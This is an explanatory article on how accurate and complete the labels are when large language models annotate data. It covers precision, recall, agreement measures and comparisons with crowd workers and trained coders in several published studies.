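# Large language models as data annotators: how accurate their labels are and what they leave out

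## What is a good label, and how can a set of labels be accurate but incomplete?

Data annotation means assigning labels to items, such as texts or images, according to written rules. An annotator might mark a tweet as political or not, or list the animals in a photograph. People used to do nearly all of this work. Since 2023, researchers and companies have given more and more of it to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because the models are fast and cost very little per label.

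Such labels can be mostly correct but still incomplete. Even in ordinary data, a set of labels can be right on 97 items in 100 and still miss half of the items the annotator was looking for, if those items are rare.

### What labels are for and who makes them

Much annotation is used to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. Labels also serve as an answer key for scoring other systems. Social scientists often use labels as their measurements. The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe measurement in *The Measurement Revolution?* as reducing a complicated reality to a simple variable. For instance, a newspaper article becomes a yes or a no on whether it discusses uncertainty about economic policy.

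Before language models, researchers had two main ways to get text labelled, according to *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). They could train coders, typically research assistants, who were good but expensive, or hire crowd workers, who were paid per item on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually had little training for the task. Many projects had assistants label a small set carefully and crowd workers label the bulk of the data. But crowd platforms have too few speakers of many languages. For *BRIGHTER* (2025), Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues collected emotion labels for nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. They used Mechanical Turk for English and a similar platform for Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar, and recruited fluent speakers directly for many of the other languages.

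Annotators work from a codebook, the written definitions and rules that determine when each label applies. In the scheme used in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026), each label's entry contains a definition, criteria for including and excluding items, and examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives a small codebook for grading how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets a 0 because it doesn't explain what preparing involves. A goal that names the Friday tutorial and the five articles to read for it gets a 2.

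Codebooks tend to leave out some of what coders know. Trained coders settle hard cases in discussion and may never write down the conventions they agree on. Tai and Li point to a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits. Its original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, while independent coders working from the published text reached about 0.43. Often the codebook isn't published at all. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates text classification from political science papers, and its research team had to draft codebooks from the articles because most of the original studies had not released theirs.

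A reference label is the label, usually from trained people, against which others are scored. Researchers also call it a gold label or "ground truth", which can suggest more certainty than it deserves. For Dell and Rambachan, ground truth is only the result of carefully applying a well-specified definition, and the definition may itself be poor. Fang and colleagues add that even carefully built reference sets may contain mistakes. So a good label is the one that a careful reader applying the codebook would choose. Completeness is a property of the whole set, so checking the assigned labels one by one against this standard will not show whether the set is complete.

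To get labels from a language model, a researcher puts the codebook into a prompt, the text that instructs the model. The prompt is zero-shot if the model gets instructions but no labelled examples and no training for the task. In their test of ChatGPT against crowd workers, Gilardi and colleagues gave both the same instructions and fed the model one tweet at a time, opening a new session for each so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. In condensed form, and with an invented tweet, one of their prompts looks like this:

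> "Content moderation" means screening what users post on social media and deciding whether it may stay up. A tweet is relevant if it directly concerns content moderation, and irrelevant if it does not or if it is itself an example of moderated content. Please label this tweet as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0): "Facebook should publish the rules it uses to take posts down."

### Four forms of task, and what silence means in each

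This prompt asks a yes/no question, so the annotator has to write a 0 to record a "no". But even an explicit "no" can be ambiguous. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four language models label Bengali social media comments and told them to answer "No" whenever they could not tell whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. A "No" on the hate label may therefore mean "not hateful" or "unclear".

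Other tasks ask for one label out of many. Gilardi and colleagues had annotators sort tweets about content moderation into six topics, including the suspension of Donald Trump's account, complaints, and "other", a fallback label for tweets that fit nowhere else. Annotators can choose only one topic, so a tweet that complains about the Trump suspension gets only one of the two labels that fit it. The missing label doesn't mean that anyone judged that topic to be absent.

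In a multi-label task, an item may have no labels, one or several. Muhammad and colleagues asked their annotators to tick every emotion that applied to a text, or "neutral" if none did. An annotator who ticks "neutral" explicitly reports that no emotion applies, but when an annotator ticks only joy, the only evidence that fear is absent is its unticked box. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) formalise this difference in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*. With L possible labels, a one-label task assigns each item a single value from 1 to L, while a multi-label task assigns it a row of L entries, each 1 (applies) or 0 (does not apply). Real data need a further value, ∅, for a label that nobody checked. A common convention, "assume negative", turns every ∅ into a 0. This produces implicit negatives, which are items counted as lacking a category only because no one labelled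 them for it.

Treating a missing label as a negative is usually right. In MS-COCO, a fully annotated collection of photographs, a given label is negative about 96% of the time, according to *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (2021). *LexGLUE* (2021), a benchmark for legal language, includes a set of contract terms in which 95.5% of the examples have no label, and an empty list is the correct answer for those examples.

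An empty box can also mean that the annotator skipped the item. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three assistants label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, with "no emotion" as one of the options. One assistant labelled emotions in just 184 sentences and left most of the rest blank. This assistant's agreement with the other two was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 when blanks counted as negatives, and between 0.38 and 0.40 on the 184 labelled sentences alone. Most of the increase comes from no longer counting blanks as negatives, but some probably comes from which sentences remained, since the other two assistants also agreed more with each other on those sentences (0.49, up from 0.38).

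In extraction, the remaining form, the annotator marks stretches of text, called spans, such as the names of people and places (entities). Almost every negative is implicit. *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2020) uses the sentence "Jack and Mary are from New York". A text of n words contains n(n+1)/2 possible spans, so these seven words contain 28, and three of them are entities. An annotator who marks only "Jack" leaves 27 spans unmarked. Of these, 25 are correctly unmarked, but "Mary" and "New York" are missed entities, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 25. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) handles part of this problem with a rule worth copying, which counts unmarked text in a human-annotated collection as a negative only for the entity types that the collection was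 meant to cover.

### Measuring correctness and completeness

For a single category, every decision falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a label that belongs there, and a false positive (FP) is one that does not. A miss, or false negative (FN), is an item that should carry the label and lacks it. A true negative (TN) is an item that rightly goes without. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

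- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- Precision, the share of assigned labels that are right: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of items that should carry the label and do: TP / (TP + FN)

Many papers merge precision and recall into one number, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators, or two runs of one model, give the same label, so it needs no reference labels. Some of that agreement would arise even if both labelled at random, particularly when one label is very common. Chance-corrected measures subtract it. Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement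 with expected disagreement, as 1 − D_o / D_e, and works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. Kappa assumes that each item has only one label, so in multi-label tasks analysts such as Ohman and Koufakou compute agreement separately for each label, as if it were a yes/no question.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 news articles report a protest. A human or machine annotator labels 27 of the 1,000 "protest", and 25 of those labels are correct.

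| | Protest | No protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "protest" | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Not labelled "protest" | 25 | 948 | 973 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (25 + 948) / 1,000, or 97.3%, and precision is 25 / 27, or 93%. But recall is 25 / 50, or 50%, which means the annotator missed half the protests.

The high accuracy comes mostly from the 948 articles correctly labeled "no". An annotator who labeled all 1,000 articles "no" without reading them would score 95%. Kappa between the annotator and the reference is lower. The agreement expected by chance is 0.027 × 0.05 + 0.973 × 0.95 = 0.9257, so kappa is (0.973 − 0.9257) / (1 − 0.9257), about 0.64. For the annotator who always answers "no", it is exactly 0. But kappa does not separate misses from false positives (it is still 0.64 if the annotator and the reference are swapped), and two annotators who miss the same 25 articles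 can have perfect kappa with each other.

How much the gap matters depends on how the labels are used. A researcher estimating how common protest coverage is would report 2.7% instead of 5%. If the labels were used to evaluate another system, a flawless system that found all 50 protests would appear to have 50% precision, because the 25 articles the labels missed would count as false positives.

A model can miss many of the items in a category and still have high accuracy only if the category is rare. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a zero-shot model judged whether two shop listings described the same product, for 2,194 pairs. Precision was 0.999, recall 0.902 and accuracy 0.951. Those figures imply that about half the pairs were matches and that nearly all of the model's 108 errors were misses. If one pair in twenty had been a match, the same error rates would have produced an accuracy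 above 99%. This is why Fang and colleagues advise reporting precision and recall for each category alongside a chance-corrected score.

Recall can also mislead, because it is measured against reference labels that may be wrong. Tai and Li ran an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B, on news reports of political violence in Pakistan. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.46, much like the protest example. When they read a sample of the reports on which the model and the reference disagreed, they found that near-identical accounts of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, so some of the model's apparent misses may not be mistakes.

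### Three kinds of incompleteness

The 25 protest articles are missed items because they belong to the category but the labels don't show it. "Mary" and "New York" are also missed items, but within a sentence. Without reference labels, one can at least compare how much different annotators mark. Graehl found that Gemma-4-31B's annotations had about 80% of the coverage of GPT-6-Luna's. Coverage is not the same as recall, since the model that marks more may be marking things it shouldn't, but a gap that large is worth investigating.

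A set can also be incomplete when every item has a correct label, because second or third labels are missing. Suppose 100 texts each express two emotions and the annotator records one per text, always correctly. Precision is 100% but recall is 50%, and checking for unlabelled texts or wrong labels would not reveal the gap. In the Hemingway data, the two diligent assistants gave roughly 2.1 and 2.3 emotions to each sentence they labelled, while the third gave 1.1. Language models may be prone to similar omissions. The experiments in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025), all on Llama models, suggest that they predict labels one at a time rather than jointly.

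Lost information is hardest to notice when an annotator gives a broad label where a specific one was needed. *Arbor* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) describes merging two collections of ship photographs. One labels container ships "container ship", while the other labels them only "cargo ship". Bulk carriers, another type of cargo ship, appear only in the second collection. Every label in the merged data is true, yet a search for bulk carriers returns nothing. Each "cargo ship" label would count as correct if scoring required only the broad category, but as a miss if it required the type of ship. A broad label is not always a mistake, though. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that some pictures are too ambiguous to support a more specific label than "bird", and an annotator who wrote "bank swallow" for one of these would be guessing.

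## Do zero-shot labels match or beat those of crowd workers?

Since 2023, language models have mostly beaten individual crowd workers at labelling text. The size of the lead depends a good deal on how carefully the researchers managed the workers and whether they compared the model with single workers or with the pooled votes of many.

### The 2023 test

The claim that zero-shot labels match or beat those of crowd workers drew wide attention in spring 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues published their test of ChatGPT. For an earlier project on the debate over content moderation, they had trained political science students to label tweets and news articles. They gave the same codebooks to workers on Mechanical Turk and to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The test covered 6,183 texts. The annotators had to judge a text's relevance, its topic, its stance on Section 230 (the US law that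 shields websites from liability for what their users post), whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of fourteen policy frames it used, such as morality or public opinion.

The team tried to get good workers by accepting only people in the United States with Amazon's "Masters" status, an approval rate above 90% and at least 50 approved jobs. Two workers labelled each text, and nobody could label more than a fifth of the texts in a task.

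The model was more accurate than the workers on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Its absolute accuracy was less impressive. On relevance, which has only two possible answers, it ranged from 59% to 83%:

| Texts | Number | Model's accuracy on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on content moderation, 2020–21 | 2,382 | 70% |
| News articles on content moderation, 2020–21 | 1,606 | 81% |
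| Tweets by members of the US Congress, 2017–22 | 1,856 | 83% |
| English tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | 59% |

Random guessing would get 50%. The team had added the 2023 tweets to check that the model wasn't just remembering texts from its training data. It attributed the low score on them to the prompt, which gave no examples of tweets about the suspension of particular users. At this level of accuracy, the model's 25-point lead is due as much to the workers' poor results as to its own good ones.

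Gilardi and colleagues also measured consistency by running the model twice on every text at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The two runs gave the same label 91% of the time at the higher temperature and 97% at the lower one. Two trained annotators agreed on 79% of texts, and two crowd workers on 56%. A label from the model cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

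### How well the result holds up

A text counted towards accuracy only if both trained annotators gave it the same label. They agreed on 79% of texts on average, so about a fifth were excluded, presumably the harder ones. The accuracies in the table are therefore probably higher than the model would have achieved on all the texts. The model's lead over the crowd workers is more reliable, because the workers were scored on the same texts. The lead also tended to be larger on tasks where the trained annotators agreed less (a correlation of −0.37), so excluding the hard texts may have made it look smaller.

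The consistency figures are much weaker evidence. The 97% is how often the model agreed with itself, while the 79% is how often two different people agreed. A model that called every tweet irrelevant would agree with itself 100% of the time. The study has no comparable human figure, which would require one student to label the same tweets twice.

Later results show that a model's consistency across repeated runs can be a poor guide to whether people agree on a label. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean ran seven openly available models ten times on each of 1,400 political texts. Google's Gemma 3 27B changed its answer at least once on 0.9% of the texts that three human coders had labelled the same way, and on only 2.0% of those on which the coders had disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer on far more texts, 11% of the first group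 and 41% of the second.

In April 2023, while the study was still a draft, Turkopticon responded to it in *Beware the Hype* (2023). Turkopticon is an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers that began as a website where they could warn each other about bad requesters, the people who post tasks. The workers objected that the draft covered only tweets and had not been peer reviewed, and that ChatGPT itself depends on people who check its output. They also complained that requesters who get bad data tend to blame bots or "low skill" workers when they should look at the design of their own tasks.

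The first two objections no longer apply, because the version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* includes news articles. The complaint about task design has held up better, and some of the evidence for it comes from a study in which crowd workers did worse than the model.

### A task with a known answer

If human labels are the answer key, a model can't score better than the people who supplied them. Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with a factual answer. He took 500 tweets US senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. GPT-4, crowd workers and two political scientists guessed whether each tweet's author was a Democrat or a Republican.

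In a trial run without strict quality checks, the Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance. Törnberg then admitted only workers with the platform's Masters qualification, put four questions with obvious answers into each batch of 50, and rejected anyone who got any of them wrong or whose overall accuracy was no better than guessing. Ten workers labelled each tweet. Their most common answer was more accurate than the experts' labels, although most individual workers did worse than the experts. GPT-4 was more accurate than the experts, every individual worker and the workers' most common answer.

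The same platform produced either noise or better-than-expert labels, depending on the set-up. Most requesters couldn't copy all of the better set-up, because rejecting workers who perform at chance level requires already knowing the right answers. But this filter favored the workers in the comparison, which makes the model's better result more convincing.

Labeling the tweets often required some background knowledge. One praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon serve on the highest court. GPT-4 answered Republican and explained that the tweet probably referred to Amy Coney Barrett, Donald Trump's nominee to the Supreme Court. Seven of the ten workers also answered Republican. Every group guessed Democrat too often, and the crowd workers did so most often.

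The journal version, Törnberg's (2024) *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, extends the test to politicians in 11 countries. It reports that GPT-4 was 93.4% accurate in the United States and somewhat less accurate elsewhere. Only the US part includes crowd workers and experts.

However, guessing a senator's party is an unusual annotation task. There is no codebook to apply, and the tweets had been public for years, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. Because each party wrote exactly half of the tweets and "unclear" was not an allowed answer, the test can't show whether a model overlooks a rare category or resorts to a fallback label.

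### A well-run crowd

Crowdsourcing researchers raised the more basic objection that hardly anyone uses single crowd labels without further processing. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* that experienced requesters check the work as it arrives, remove weak workers and combine several labels per item. Many comparisons with language models skipped these steps and relied on Masters status, which He and colleagues consider an ineffective filter. Gilardi and colleagues collected two labels per text but did not combine them.

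Combining labels from several workers can make them much more accurate. Suppose that each worker answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of three workers is then right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and the majority of five 84%. The gain shrinks when workers tend to mislabel the same texts, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share.

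He et al. built such a pipeline on Mechanical Turk. Workers sorted 3,177 sentence segments from the abstracts of 200 scientific papers into background, purpose, method, finding or "other". The papers all dated from 2022 or later, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them. Workers needed a 98% approval rate over at least 3,000 jobs and had to pass a paid qualification task with a video tutorial. The team released the abstracts in batches of 50, labelled ten per batch by hand, and used these to find and remove workers who repeatedly made mistakes. In total, 415 workers supplied 127,080 labels through two interfaces, 20 per segment in each, and the team tried eight methods of combining them.

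The best combination reached 81.5%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. This gap of about two points is statistically significant, but much smaller than the 25 points Gilardi and colleagues found. The tasks differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. But GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, which Gilardi and colleagues used, and that should have widened the gap if anything.

Crowd workers were better than GPT-4 at recognising findings but worse at everything else. When the team added GPT-4's labels to those from one of the interfaces, two of the eight methods beat the model alone, with accuracies of 87.5% and 87.0%. These were the best two of eight results, so a requester who had to choose a method in advance might well gain less.

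### Cost, and the end of Mechanical Turk

Low price was half of the original case for using a model, but how much a model saves now depends on which one is used. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares annotators who marked which features of a product or service a review praises or criticises. Three crowd labels for one example cost £0.41 in total, which is not far from the estimated cost of about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. A model that the researchers host themselves would cost at most $0.0025 per example.

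Crowd prices can also be misleading when much of the work is unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, and the researchers disregarded 23 of their 41 crowd workers. The nominal price was $40.98 per 100 examples. If that covers all 41 workers and each did a similar amount, 100 usable examples cost about $93. Local students charged $68.75 for the same number and were more accurate.

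It has also become harder to know whether a crowd label comes from a person. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, who found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. When workers do this, a study that compares a model with the crowd is partly comparing models with each other. AI use probably didn't distort the results of Gilardi and colleagues much. Their workers agreed with each other only 56% of the time, which would be surprisingly low if many of them had been pasting tweets into ChatGPT.

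Researchers can no longer repeat the 2023 comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026).

### Newer models against PhD students

The most thorough recent comparison, by Nakamura and colleagues, tests models against both crowd workers and more attentive readers. They took one yes/no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent or whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat. For each question, they drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen models labelled all the texts, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, also labelled the texts themselves, using the same codebooks and without discussing hard cases.

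They didn't use reference labels. Instead they asked whether a model agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. They split the studies into those where their own alpha was above 0.4 and those where it was below:

| | Agreement among the three coders | Agreement between coders and models, except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven higher-reliability tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
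| Seven lower-reliability tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The recent models do about as well as another PhD student would. On the harder tasks, they agreed with the coders slightly more than the coders agreed with each other, but the coders' own agreement was low. For emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, the coders' alpha was −0.02, which is no better than chance.

The three coders had no training or practice round for the tasks. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a properly trained team would probably have agreed more, so the human benchmark might have been higher with other coders. The sample also has few examples of rare categories. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so each coder marked fewer than about 14 of 100 texts as positive. Raw agreement in these studies was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45, and a single changed label can shift alpha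 considerably.

The codebooks may also have favoured the models, because GPT-5.5 had helped to draft them. To check, the team repeated the exercise on three more datasets with codebooks written by other researchers. When sorting sentences from party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who reached 0.45 with each other. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12 categories, the same two models matched the original labels better (0.64 and 0.67) than the PhD students did (0.46). So the main result doesn't depend on yes/no questions or on the team's own codebooks. But each text still received only one label per task, so the tests can't show whether models leave out second and third labels.

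### Texts that divide people also divide models

An average alpha might not reveal that a model mislabels texts that people find easy. To check, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time and looked at whether the other two agreed. On the higher-reliability tasks, the models matched the set-aside coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. On the lower-reliability tasks, they did so on 81% and 65%. Each text had only two possible labels, so when two coders disagreed, the third was always in the majority. The models therefore sided with the majority on 66% of split texts in the higher-reliability tasks, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

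These figures give a rough idea of how much the 2023 study raised measured accuracy by scoring only texts that annotators agreed on. If a fifth of the texts are contested, and a model correctly labels 66% of those and 89% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 84%. Excluding the contested texts raises it to 89%.

The models also disagreed with one another. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answer "yes". The score is 0 when all models agree, 0.26 when two of the 13 dissent, and 0.5 when the models split evenly. On the higher-reliability tasks, the score averaged 0.075 where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split.

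Expertise didn't make the contested texts easier to label. Five specialists labelled 20 texts each from two of the studies. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, exactly the same rates as the PhD students.

On the same texts, two crowd workers agreed 60% of the time where the models agreed and 66% where the models disagreed. Low agreement on texts that are easy for other annotators suggests inattention or a misread codebook more than ambiguity.

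The workers came from a larger experiment in June 2026, for which the team recruited 165 Americans through another platform, CloudResearch Connect. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one study, again half easy and half contested by the models' own standard. The team blocked copying and pasting and used several checks for bots. Across the 14 studies, alpha averaged 0.20 between workers and PhD students and 0.33 between models and PhD students. In 11 studies, the models agreed with the students more than the workers did. The largest exception was a question about whether Chinese state media portrayed Western countries as dysfunctional, where the workers reached 0.43 and the models 0.22.

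Each study used only 20 texts, so the figures for single studies are very uncertain. The average gap of 0.13 is more certain (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.23). But it compares models with individual workers, so He and colleagues' objection applies here too. The pooled vote of ten workers might have come closer. Pooling the three PhD students' labels by majority vote, for instance, raised the models' alpha with those students by 0.08.

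### What a clearer codebook changes

If much of the disagreement comes from unclear rules, better rules should reduce it for everyone. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their worst tasks, labeling advice US officials gave during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether a text was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters, and many texts contained both. The revised codebook had fuller definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases.

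Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, several of them at between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

The human improvement is weaker evidence for the revised codebook, because the same three people were labelling the same texts for a second time and one of them had written the new rules. This can't explain the improvement in the models, which keep no memory of an earlier round, or the difference among crowd workers, who were randomly assigned a codebook. Alpha was 0.05 among the ten workers given the original version and 0.36 among the twelve given the revised one. Their agreement with the PhD students differed less, at 60% and 66%, and that difference could be due to chance.

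Workers from the same pool labelled the same texts far more consistently when the instructions were better. This comparison covers only one task and 20 texts, but it is close to a direct test of Turkopticon's earlier claim about requesters.

Clear rules also seem to matter more than other parts of a prompt. Nakamura and colleagues tested 64 versions of each prompt on seven openly available models, adding and removing parts such as a definition, a role for the model to play or a request to reason step by step. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the coders the most, but only by about three percentage points on average.

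A codebook can also increase agreement in a way that causes errors. If it tells annotators to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear, they will agree more often but miss every unclear text that belongs to the category. Nakamura and colleagues warn against forcing unclear texts into a category, and propose statistical bounds that leave the labels of those texts open.

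## On which tasks are the labels accurate, and who is wrong when they differ from people's?

The quality of a model's labels varies widely between tasks, even when the texts are the same. Newer models score higher on most tasks, but even the best do badly on a few. A model can also score low because the human labels are mistaken or because the codebook allows both the model's answer and the human's.

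### GPT-4 on 27 tasks

*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) reports one of the first broad tests. GPT-4 redid 27 annotation tasks from 11 datasets used in recent social science articles, covering more than 200,000 texts. The team got the datasets from password-protected archives or from the original researchers, so GPT-4 had probably not seen the labels in training. They turned each category into a separate yes/no question and scored GPT-4's answers against the original human labels. They could revise each codebook once after reading the model's mistakes on a separate batch of texts, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

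| Measure | Lowest task | Median task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.674 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| Precision | 0.033 | 0.650 | 0.957 |
| Recall | 0.250 | 0.829 | 0.982 |
| F1 | 0.059 | 0.707 | 0.969 |

The median accuracy is much higher than the median F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which excludes the true negatives that are included in accuracy.

A made-up task shows how large the effect is. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), a later version of the study, reports that the median category applied to 24.5% of the texts. In a set of 1,000 texts with that prevalence and the median precision and recall, the category applies to 245 texts. GPT-4 finds 203 of them, misses 42, and wrongly labels another 109. Those 151 errors give it an accuracy of 85%. F1 ignores the 646 texts that GPT-4 correctly left unlabeled, so it is only 0.73, or (2 × 203) / (2 × 203 +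 151). If the category applied to only 5% of the texts, the same precision and recall would give an accuracy of 97%, and F1 would still be 0.73.

On nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4's precision or recall was below 0.5, meaning that more than half of the labels it assigned were wrong or that it missed more than half of the items it should have found. Both measures were below 0.5 on three of those tasks. Both exceeded 0.7 on eight of the 27.

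Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, which means that on those tasks GPT-4 applied a label wrongly more often than it missed a correct one. Revising the codebook usually raised precision a little, but recall fell more often than it rose.

The subject of the texts did not reliably predict the score. F1 was 0.26 on one question about a collection of political speeches and 0.81 on another question about the same collection. According to Pangakis and Wolken, GPT-4 did well on tasks that resemble summarising. It did worse when the annotator needed cultural knowledge, such as to distinguish national, racial and religious identities, or had to infer something about the surrounding conversation.

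Pangakis and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for each label at least seven times. Accuracy was 19 percentage points higher when all the answers were the same than when they varied, so variation helps to find difficult texts. But GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 85% of the texts, and given its mean accuracy of 0.855, roughly two thirds of its errors must have been on those texts.

### The same kind of test in 2026

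Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) updated such comparisons in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They tested 19 language models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 tasks from an earlier benchmark by Ziems and colleagues, using the same test items and zero-shot prompts. The scores below are macro-F1 multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The last column shows scores for RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that Ziems and colleagues had trained on labelled examples of each task.

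| Task | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best zero-shot model in 2026 | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of figurative language | 17.5 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Change in a word's meaning | 21.2 | 84.9 | 62.3 |
| Misinformation | 26.9 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Ideology of news media | 51.5 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Stance | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Emotion | 50.6 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Implicit hate | 3.7 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Empathy in peer support | 6.4 | 31.4 | 71.6 |

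The best 2026 model beat the 2023 GPT-4 on every task except stance and one that asked for a character's trope. Some of the old scores are below what random guessing would get (26.9 against 50 on misinformation), so part of the gain may come from models answering in a usable format. The trained RoBERTa still won on 9 of the 17 tasks for which it had a score, even though Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best newer model for each task after seeing the results, which favoured the newer models.

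Empathy is the strangest case, because every model scored below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. The human labels can't be just noise, since RoBERTa learned to reproduce them fairly well from examples. More likely, the annotators followed a convention that the prompt doesn't convey. If so, a clearer prompt or some labelled examples would help more than a stronger model.

The study focused on Jev, a commercial "decision model" released in September 2026. A decision model picks one answer from a fixed list and gives a probability for each option, rather than writing text. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks in the main comparison, by a median of 11.6 points, but the best language model cost a median of 44 times as much.

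A stated probability is useful if it shows which labels to distrust. On the median task, 81.5% of Jev's labels were right when its confidence was at least 0.9. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept only Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.8 and passed the other items to Gemini 3.8 Flash, median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and the cost was 56% of Gemini's. But confidence scores that are reliable on one task may not be reliable on another. On empathy, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of those labels were right.

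### Specialist fields and less-resourced languages

Models may do badly when a task needs specialist knowledge, but their accuracy also varies widely within a single field. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 items from each of five datasets labelled by experts in finance, law and biomedicine, along with the experts' full guidelines. With a plain prompt, the best model was 86.5% accurate on CUAD, a collection of contracts, and 47% on FoDS, which is about court decisions. These two law datasets had the highest and lowest of the best scores, and the other three were between 67.5% and 79.5%.

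More reasoning did little to improve accuracy. Asking the models to think step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Two models built for longer reasoning, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely showed a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy did rise when three models saw each other's labels and reasons and could revise their own labels, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom changed its label, even when another model had the right answer. These models are now one or two generations old, so the scores matter less than the differences between tasks in the same field.

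In ethnography, the reference labels are harder to judge. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures, with 115 features to label, such as a ritual's function and duration. A single expert had labelled nearly all of these features. Without a second expert's labels, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from one person's way of reading.

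In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 Bangla social media comments and had 17 models label them for hate speech. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often had F1 scores below 45%. Models also gave different labels when the prompt told them to answer as a woman or as a man, or when the task was reworded. Larger models were not reliably better.

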